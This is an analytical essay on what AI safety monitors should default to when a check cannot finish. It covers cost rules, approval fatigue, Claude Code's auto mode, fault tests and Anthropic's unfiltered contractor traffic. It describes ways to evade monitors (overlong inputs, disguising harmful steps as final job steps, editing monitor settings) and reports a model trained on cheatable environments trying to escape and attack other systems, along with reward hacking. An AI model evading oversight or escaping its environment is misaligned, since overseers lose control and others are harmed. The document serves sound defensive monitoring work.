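The DSA gives people in the EU a right to challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. This shows that an appeal process can correct tens of millions of mistakes that platforms would otherwise have left in place. The 30% rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

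Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers decisions by six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Where the Centre could review the content, it disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up, rising to 70% for posts that users had reported as hate speech. Publish-first platforms therefore make both kinds of mistake, and an appeal process open only to people whose posts were removed would find only the wrongful removals. Because these disputes are also self-selected, the percentages don't establish which kind of mistake is more common on the platforms.

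The Centre has its own default for checks it cannot complete. If a platform does not supply the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favor without seeing it. That can mean restoring a post or taking one down, depending on what the user wanted, so the rule is neither consistently fail-open nor fail-closed. The rule counts the missing evidence against the platform, but the Centre's decisions are not binding.

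The Centre decided 72% of its cases by this default, mostly disputes over suspended accounts. It saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases and sided with the user in only 35% of them. If the cases it decided without seeing the content were similar, about two-thirds of its default decisions on suspensions favored users whom the platform had rightly suspended.

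## Choosing a default for each kind of input or action

Appeals Centre Europe applies the same rule whenever a platform withholds the disputed content, regardless of the stakes. The operator of an AI monitor can instead set a different default for each kind of input or action, by comparing the harm from wrongly allowing it with the harm from wrongly blocking it.

### A rule for comparing costs

Let *q* now be the chance that an over-limit input is harmful. Let *H* be the damage a harmful input would do, *m* the share of that damage that later safeguards would prevent, and *C* the cost of wrongly stopping a harmless input. On average, letting the input through costs *q* × *H* × (1 − *m*), and stopping it costs (1 − *q*) × *C*. The operator should therefore stop the input when

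*q* × *H* × (1 − *m*) > (1 − *q*) × *C*

Suppose a harmful input would do $200,000 of damage, a wrongful stop would waste $5 of somebody's time, and there are no later safeguards, so *m* is 0.

| Chance that the input is harmful | Average cost of passing it | Average cost of stopping it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 | $5 | Pass |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $5 | Stop |

The two costs are equal when *q* = *C* / (*C* + *H*(1 − *m*)), which is about 1 in 40,000 here. Few operators can estimate *q* that precisely. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 40,000, an operator would have to read about 120,000 over-limit inputs and find none harmful. The rule is more useful for sorting actions, because *H* can differ between them by a factor of thousands. For example, if a bad edit costs $50 to undo, stopping edits is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 11 is harmful.

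Later safeguards can change which default is better. If a backup would prevent 90% of the damage, passing an input with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm costs $2 on average instead of $20, and passing becomes cheaper. The operator should count only safeguards that still work when the monitor fails. A backup the agent can delete doesn't count, and neither does later human review if the reviewers are overloaded too, as they were on content platforms in 2020.

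A "safe" verdict on an input beyond the monitor's usable limit also lowers *q*, but perhaps not by enough to make passing cheaper than stopping. At 256 words, a "safe" verdict from Qwen3Guard-Gen would cut the $20 to about $3, so passing would be cheaper. At 32,768 words, it would cut the $20 only to $14, and stopping would still be cheaper.

### When people or agents can choose to exceed the limit

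Sampling over-limit inputs from ordinary traffic is a reliable way to estimate *q* only if nobody can choose to exceed the limit. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a month, of which 10,000 are over the limit and 10 are harmful. If harmful inputs are no longer than others, *q* is 1 in 100,000 and failing open is the better choice under the rule. But if the people behind those 10 inputs learn that long inputs go unchecked and lengthen theirs past the limit, *q* rises a hundredfold to about 1 in 1,000, and passing an over-limit input costs $200 on average.

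This also makes *q* misleading under a fail-closed default. People with harmful inputs have no reason to make them too long, so nearly everything the system stops for length may be harmless. But *q* could rise as soon as the default changed, so a low value doesn't show that failing open would be safe. A more cautious estimate divides the expected number of all harmful inputs by the number of over-limit inputs, on the assumption that every harmful sender will exceed the limit if that helps. Research on AI control applies the same caution to agents by planning for models that may work against their operators.

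The right default also depends on why the monitor failed. During a short outage at a supplier, the unchecked inputs are probably much like any others, so ordinary traffic is a reasonable guide to *q*. But senders can control the length of an input, the number of attachments and the volume of requests, so ordinary traffic may be a poorer guide when one of these causes the failure. The same action may therefore need one default for outages and another for excessive length.

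### The case for failing open

One argument for failing open is that it keeps the system available. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster, can require an outside check to approve each change. Cisco warns that a single failed check can prevent Kubernetes from starting its own components and eventually bring down the whole cluster. If the monitor runs on that cluster, it may be unable to restart. But Cisco's remedy is to exempt those components from the check, which lets the operator fail closed for everything else. VMware Tanzu's *Admission Control* recommends failing closed for security checks but accepts failing open for non-critical ones, possibly with a later process to correct what got through.

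A wrongful stop costs far more than $5 when the use is urgent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff, while responding to an attack, sent real attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell the defenders from an attacker. These blocks were false positives, but an overloaded monitor that failed closed would also have blocked the requests. If a wrongful stop during an attack costs $5,000, stopping is worthwhile only when *q* is above about 1 in 41.

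Failing open for everyone would be a poor solution because it would also help attackers. A provider could instead approve known security teams in advance, and those teams could prepare an alternative model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

The argument from small, reversible harms is the most convincing if the harm really is reversible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about the permissions they give to agents. The practitioners cared about whether an action could be undone as well as its type, and the researchers suggest that permission requests should show how to reverse the action. Reversing it still requires somebody to notice the mistake while the old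 version exists.

Reading a file changes nothing, but it can disclose sensitive data, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the detailed questions, 98.1% were more willing to allow read-only actions than other actions. Yet 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, while only 23.4% would never let one delete anything.

### The case for failing closed

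Failing closed makes sense when the possible harm is large or permanent, or when people can exceed the limit on purpose. But it also lets anyone who can overload the monitor halt the service. If a service handles 10,000 harmless requests an hour and each blocked request costs $5, halting it for an hour costs $50,000. Failing open for that hour could be worse, because whoever caused the overload may have a harmful input ready.

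A better response is to give each account its own share of the monitor's capacity. If an account exceeds its share, the monitor fails closed for that account while the others continue. Someone with many accounts could still use up the total capacity, so the operator may also want to reserve some for established customers.

Users may also respond to frequent stops by switching the protection off. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

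The cost rule can include this reaction. Suppose one wrongful stop in 1,000 leads a user to switch the monitor off, and the lost protection costs $16,000 on average. That adds $16 to the cost of each wrongful stop, for a total of $21. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, passing the input costs $20, which is now slightly less than stopping it. An organization can avoid some of this cost by preventing users from turning the monitor off, as Claude Code lets administrators do. Users may still move to another tool, so reducing wrongful stops is the more lasting solution.

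### Approval fatigue

Asking a person does not reliably avoid a fail-open or fail-closed default, because people who get too many requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues found that 33.6% of respondents had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved requests by default. The true figures may be higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

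*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent had blanket approval, which some users had given to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. Because the study examined only reports of damage, it can't establish how often blanket approval leads to damage.

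Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command. But interrupting helps only if the person notices a problem in time, so it is a better safeguard for long tasks than for a single irreversible command.

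### The evidence behind auto mode's August 2026 default

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, arguing that an automated check was safer than the way users usually approve requests. Its main evidence was the study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

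The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in total, so these testers, as a second check, would have caught only about 5% of its misses.

Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned this study. Developers protecting their own projects might do better than the testers did, but they would have to do much better to match the classifier.

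Data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The rejections show that users examine some requests, although people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

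Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research tried synthetic attacks on the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance to such attacks.

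Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own test, Codex's reviewer model refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. This is close to the 89%, but the two companies used different tests, so the figures can't be used to judge which reviewer is better.

This evidence supports using an automated check instead of routine human approval. It doesn't directly show what should happen when the check can't finish, because the studies compared people with a working classifier. But the testers did worse as long sessions went on, which suggests that asking the user is a weak fallback late in a session.

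### When asking a person is worth the cost

The cost rule can show how reliable a person must be. Suppose asking costs $1 for the interruption, the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, and the person catches a share *r* of harmful actions and never refuses a harmless one. Asking then costs

$1 + $20 × (1 − *r*)

on average. This is less than the $5 cost of stopping the action only if the person catches more than 80% of harmful actions. With the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking would cost about $18, nearly as much as the $20 cost of passing everything unchecked.

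People may not review requests more carefully when an automated check handles the routine ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the 18 actions it took in a day went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of those seven. When a model first allowed eight routine actions, people approved 46% of the seven. The sessions were probably too short to cause much fatigue, and no real money was at stake. People may also welcome some actions outside the task, and most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

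A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions the assistant asked about. An operator who sets a default to "ask" also postpones the decision.

Asking a human to review more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the risky ones went through. When an automated check sent only 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the risky ones went through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue instead of measuring it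 in people, so the result illustrates the risk without showing how many requests are too many. It suggests that an operator should save human attention for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Stopping the source

When work arrives faster than people can review it, the operator may be able to pause the source. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, partly because of a backlog of unvetted environments. Another reason was that a fraction of training runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which Anthropic avoids because it could teach models to hide their real reasoning.

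During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the teams that owned environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged over 10% of production environments for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and opportunities for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task). It put those environments back into use only after its staff had fixed them.

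At a defect rate of 10%, stopping an unchecked environment minimizes expected damage if a defect would do more than nine times as much damage as a wrongful stop. Anthropic later tested how bad the damage could be by training a model on 80 environments known to allow cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment deliberately concentrated bad environments, so it indicates a possible harm, not the expected effect of missing a single bad environment.

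Even after the freeze, the checks missed some defects, which Anthropic suspects may have contributed to the summer's incidents. After those incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and kept some paused until people could review them.

Stopping the source works best when the operator controls it. A company can stop adding training environments or starting new agents, but it cannot stop people from writing to a public chatbot. It can refuse new conversations, which protects the ones already in progress but is still a form of failing closed.

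### A decision table for a coding agent

The table below applies these arguments to a coding agent whose monitor cannot finish a check. The system tries the fallback first and applies the default if the fallback fails or reaches its time limit. The two-minute limit comes from Claude Code, and the other times are illustrative.

| Action | Default | Fallback | Time limit | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
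| Reading files | Allow and log; stop for credentials and personal data | Retry once | 5 seconds | The user, or the data's owner for sensitive files |
| Editing a project | Allow if the old version is recoverable; otherwise stop | Retry, then save a copy of the old version | 30 seconds | The user |
| Sending data out | Stop | Use another monitor, then show the user the data and destination | 10 minutes | The user for public material; the data's owner for anything confidential |
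| Deleting production data | Stop | Ask the engineer responsible for the system | 2 minutes | That engineer, for one named deletion |
| Changing the monitor | Stop | Send a change request to an administrator | 1 day, then the request lapses | A security administrator who did not start the session |

Most of these defaults resemble what Anthropic built into Claude Code. The table's default for edits should not cover files that a computer runs automatically, such as the scripts that start a command line, because editing one can amount to running a command later. Claude Code makes the same exception in auto mode and sends edits to these files to the classifier.

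The two-minute limit applies when the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home directory. In an interactive terminal session, Claude Code shows a countdown and denies the deletion if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown, giving the user time to read. After three of these requests go unanswered in a session, Claude Code denies further ones immediately. These denials keep an unattended session from waiting all night and prevent a late answer from approving a deletion that no longer makes sense.

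The strictest rule applies to changing the monitor because one mistake could weaken every later check. *H* therefore includes any harm those checks would have prevented. Raising a length limit or turning off a log counts as changing the monitor, even if the agent does it by editing an ordinary settings file.

An override should apply to only one action. OpenAI says a Codex user can approve a denied action for a single retry, and the reviewer model receives that approval as input but can still deny the action. To override Claude Code's classifier, the user is supposed to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced upload would overwrite. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have approved out of fatigue or deadline pressure.

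Engineers make similar distinctions in their own work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) profiles three companies that Anthropic chose as examples. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when changing production infrastructure and checks each step by hand. Engineers at the other two, Nuro and Garner Health, keep personal control over messages to other people. An operator could treat such messages like other data leaving the system.

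Any table organized by type of action has a weakness because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Reading customer records and uploading a report may each be acceptable, but the upload is dangerous if the report contains the records. The operator can reduce this risk by tracking what a session has read and applying the stricter rule to everything it sends afterwards.

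### When stopping midway causes harm

Stopping an action before it starts usually leaves things as they were, but stopping a job halfway can leave a system in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. Suppose an agent is moving a customer database to a new server and has switched half of the programs that use it. If the monitor then runs out of capacity and blocks the remaining steps, some programs will write to the old database and some to the new one.

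The operator can add this damage to the cost of a wrongful stop, which may change the right default once the move has begun. Before the move begins, stopping costs $5, so with $200,000 at risk and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, the agent should not start without a completed check. If an interruption halfway would cause $20,000 of damage, stopping then is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 11.

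Avoiding that point is safer. The monitor can check the whole plan before the first step, and the operator can reserve enough time, computation and room in the context window to check the rest. This matters most in long sessions, which are likely to exceed the context window after much of the work has begun. Databases can also group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so a stop before the end leaves the old data intact.

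If a job cannot work that way, the operator should divide it into stages that are safe to stop between and prepare a tested command that restores the previous state. The agent should be able to run that command when the monitor is unavailable, because a fail-closed default would otherwise block the repair as well as the job.

Blocking one step and continuing with the rest, as Claude Code does in unattended sessions, can also cause harm. If the monitor cannot check a backup command and the agent skips it, the next step may delete the only copy of the data. The operator should mark which steps depend on earlier ones, so that blocking a step also blocks those that depend on it.

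An exception for unfinished jobs can be exploited, since an agent could present a harmful action as the last step of a job already under way. The operator therefore needs to list the permitted jobs and their steps in advance, and the exception should cover only the remaining steps of a plan the monitor has already approved. If the agent proposes a step that was not in the plan, the ordinary default applies.

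## Testing the default and detecting unchecked inputs

A decision table like the one for a coding agent records what an operator intends, but the system may do something else. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that its filters against biological weapons were off for a large group of users.

Anthropic began deploying models with blocking filters in May 2025. The Next Web, summarizing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talked with Claude and rated its replies to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left vetting these contractors to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

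The cause was a configuration error, not a capacity limit. A setting meant only for internal use turned off blocking for this traffic and stopped the system from recording flags. The default never applied because no check failed. Staff who looked for flags would have seen none, just as they would if nobody had asked for anything harmful. A daily comparison of exchanges with recorded verdicts would have shown the problem, because the contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day and none had a recorded verdict.

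### What the later review could establish

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read what the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these on the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

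This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged transcripts, staff would have had a 5% chance of picking no concerning ones even if about 34 of the 378 were concerning.

The review also can't show how much Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only flagged transcripts. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would have helped only a little. If staff had read 3,000 exchanges and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were harmful, but that could still mean up to 133,000 harmful exchanges. A better test is to plant known harmful conversations among the transcripts and count how many the model flags.

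Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Thezvi disputes the general assumption that short conversations are of little use to an attacker, because someone stuck on one step may need only one answer. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps like it were now more likely to exist.

Thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of misconfigured filters that failed to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behavior out of its training data. Nobody noticed for several generations of models. Submitting something the filters must catch, and checking whether they caught it, would have exposed the fault.

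### Fault tests

A fault test causes a failure on purpose and compares the system's response with the decision table. The tester works on a copy of the system, with dummy files and accounts, so that a wrongly approved action does no damage. A small program replaces the monitor and gives late, broken or missing replies on command, but tests of input length need the real monitor.

| Fault | Expected response | Record it should leave |
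|---|---|---|
| Input just below a length limit | The monitor reads all of it, passes the harmless version and flags the harmful one | "Complete", with equal figures for length received and length read |
| Input just above the limit | The fallback for length runs, then the default; the system does not simply retry | "Incomplete: length", both lengths and the fallback used |
| Monitor replies after the deadline | The system retries a set number of times, then applies the default | "Incomplete: timeout", the number of retries and any late verdict |
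| Empty, cut-off or unfamiliar verdict | The system treats the check as unfinished, not as "safe" or as a refusal | "Incomplete: unreadable", with the reply itself |
| Exhausted quota | The default applies to the account concerned, and other accounts carry on | Which quota ran out, when it resets and when the earlier warning went out |
| Full review queue | A blocking system holds the action, then stops it at the time limit; an offline system keeps the flag as unread | Time of arrival, priority and expiry |
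| Checking switched off | An alarm goes to the person responsible, and the default applies | Who changed the setting, when, and which traffic it affects |

The program around the monitor should write these records. If the monitor writes them itself, a setting that turns off the monitor can also stop the records from being written, as happened with the contractors.

The length tests can miss silent truncation if the harmful passage is near the start of the input. If the software silently cuts an input that is one token too long, the passage remains, the monitor flags it, and the test appears to succeed. The tester therefore also needs an input about twice the limit with the harmful passage in the second half. A "complete" verdict of "safe" on that input suggests silent truncation, and comparing the two recorded lengths will confirm it.

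The tester should run the length tests both at the length where the monitor returns an error and at its usable limit, taken from its recall curve. The monitor returns no error at the usable limit, so the tests there show whether the surrounding program enforces that limit.

The system needs a separate rule for late verdicts. Suppose a monitor times out on a deletion, the system blocks it, and a verdict of "safe" arrives ten seconds later. The system must not then run the deletion, because the agent may already be doing something else. If the system instead fails open and the late verdict is "unsafe", it should alert someone, since there may still be time to limit the damage.

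The tests have to cover every route inputs take, including the public product, the programming interface, internal tools and vendors' platforms. Anthropic's biological filters worked for ordinary customer accounts throughout the eleven months, so a test from one of those accounts would not have revealed the problem. Testing seven faults on each of five routes takes 35 tests, few enough for a program to run after every change to the models, settings or software.

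Tests on a copy cannot reveal a setting that is wrong only in the live system. The operator should therefore also test each live route, for example once a day, by sending a harmless input that the monitor is set to flag. If no flag arrives, either the monitor or the recording has failed, and with daily tests the operator learns of it within a day. Thezvi similarly suggests that turning off a monitor should set off a loud alarm.

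Anthropic now asks outside organizations to do something similar when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It found that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environments, so it asked these organizations to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and without internet access.

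A system can pass every fault test and still have a poor monitor, so the operator also needs to test the monitor's judgment by replaying records of real incidents. When Anthropic did this with the three main incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations, it found that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them. Fault tests are still necessary because a correct verdict has no effect if the software doesn't act on it.

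### Measures to track

The most useful measure starts with a count of all inputs, taken where they enter the system and before any setting can divert them. Let *N* be that count for one route on one day. Each input belongs in one of four groups:

*N* = *F* + *P* + *B* + *U*

Here *F* is the number of inputs that the monitor checked fully, *P* the number it checked only in part, *B* the number the system sent to a fallback, and *U* the number that nothing checked. The shares to track are *P*, *B* and *U*, each divided by *N*. An input with no record counts toward *U*. An input skipped because of a sampling rate or an exemption also counts toward *U*, but with the reason "by design" to distinguish it from accidental gaps.

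The operator should calculate these shares separately for each route. If a company handled 10 billion exchanges in the same eleven months, 133 million unchecked ones would raise its overall unchecked share by only 1.3 percentage points, even though the share on the contractors' route would have been 100%.

Measuring recall by input length requires planted cases with known labels, because ordinary traffic doesn't come with correct labels. The operator can add a few cases to each length band every week and report the number of cases beside each result. A drop in recall from 90% to 80% could easily be chance with 20 cases, but is unlikely to be with 500.

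Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and a person learning of it. Companies often report how long they took to fix a problem after learning of it, which can be far shorter. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models beyond their assigned work. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological filters. Although the staff responded quickly, the monitor's performance should be judged by the weeks of access before the tip.

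The average detection delay also leaves out actions nobody has found yet, and it can rise when monitoring improves, because a better search turns up old cases. The operator should therefore report the slowest cases as well as the median, and the dates of each action and its discovery.

The age of the oldest unread case shows whether reviewers are keeping up with the backlog, and the number of cases that expired unread shows how many the system dropped. The number of waiting cases is not enough by itself, because one team may clear a queue of 500 in a morning while another takes a month.

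### Why a flag may never reach a person

A monitor's flag rate measures only one step in catching an attack. Suppose a company plants 100 synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain the kind of harm the monitor should find. The monitor flags 90, a filter for false alarms keeps 36 of those, reviewers open 30 before the records expire, and they escalate 24. The company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of attacks, although reviewers escalated only 24%.

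More flags can make monitoring worse if most are false alarms that take reviewers' time away from real ones. A filter can remove some false alarms, but it may also discard real ones, as Anthropic's did. Thezvi considers losing real alarms tolerable if the losses are random, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still be caught, but dangerous if the filter keeps discarding the same kind of harm. The operator should therefore sort the planted cases by type and track each type through to the reviewers' decision.

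Outsiders can judge an offline monitor only if the company publishes figures for the whole process:

- the share of outputs it monitors, for each kind of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

The synthetic attacks must also resemble real ones, or the second and third figures will be weak evidence about real cases. Anthropic's August figures on sampling and on its filter's losses partly cover the first two items. Reviewers' decisions need testing as well. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on training environments, and it then began tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

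### Recovering from a gap

When an operator discovers that inputs have gone unchecked, the first job is to stop any automatic deletion of records, including the inputs, replies, actions taken and settings history. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, describes the review of contractor traffic as covering retained transcripts. Anthropic could not have done that review if the transcripts had been deleted.

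The same commentary reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect harm spread over many requests. That would be long enough to review a gap found within a week or two, but for an eleven-month gap, only the last month of data would remain. Longer retention would preserve more data for gaps found late, but it reduces customers' privacy, and some customers have chosen a service that retains nothing. Detecting gaps early reduces the need for longer retention.

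Next, the operator has to establish which routes, dates and software versions the gap affected, and a quick search can miss some. Anthropic explains that its first search of cybersecurity evaluations was incomplete because, to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of evaluation the search covered. If an operator publishes the scope of its search along with the findings, others can notice what is missing.

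The review should start with the cases where acting now can still prevent harm. For example, someone can change a password that an agent may have sent out, or cancel a deletion it scheduled for the weekend. A harmless-looking edit to a recoverable file can wait. Actions the system held are usually less urgent than risky ones it let through, because a held action does no harm while it waits, apart from the delay.

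Before releasing held work, the operator should repeat the fault test for whatever failed. The held work then has to go through the normal check, because approving it in bulk would turn a fail-closed outage into a fail-open one. Anthropic likewise required every repaired training environment to pass a new review after its April freeze.

Releasing the whole backlog at once could overload the monitor again. Suppose that, as in the mail server example, 1,000 inputs arrive per hour and the monitor can check 1,500, which leaves 500 spare checks an hour. Suppose also that a three-hour outage left 600 actions on hold and let 2,400 through unchecked. The operator might keep 100 of the spare checks in reserve, use 300 for held actions and use 100 for the riskiest unchecked actions. The held actions would be finished in two hours. All 400 hourly checks could then go to the remaining 2,200 unchecked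 actions, which would take another five and a half hours. Using the reserve as well would cut the total from seven and a half hours to six, but any burst of new traffic would then start another backlog.

The operator also has to correct earlier statements that assumed the checks were running. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the contractors' platforms. In August, the company raised its February rating for the risk of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".
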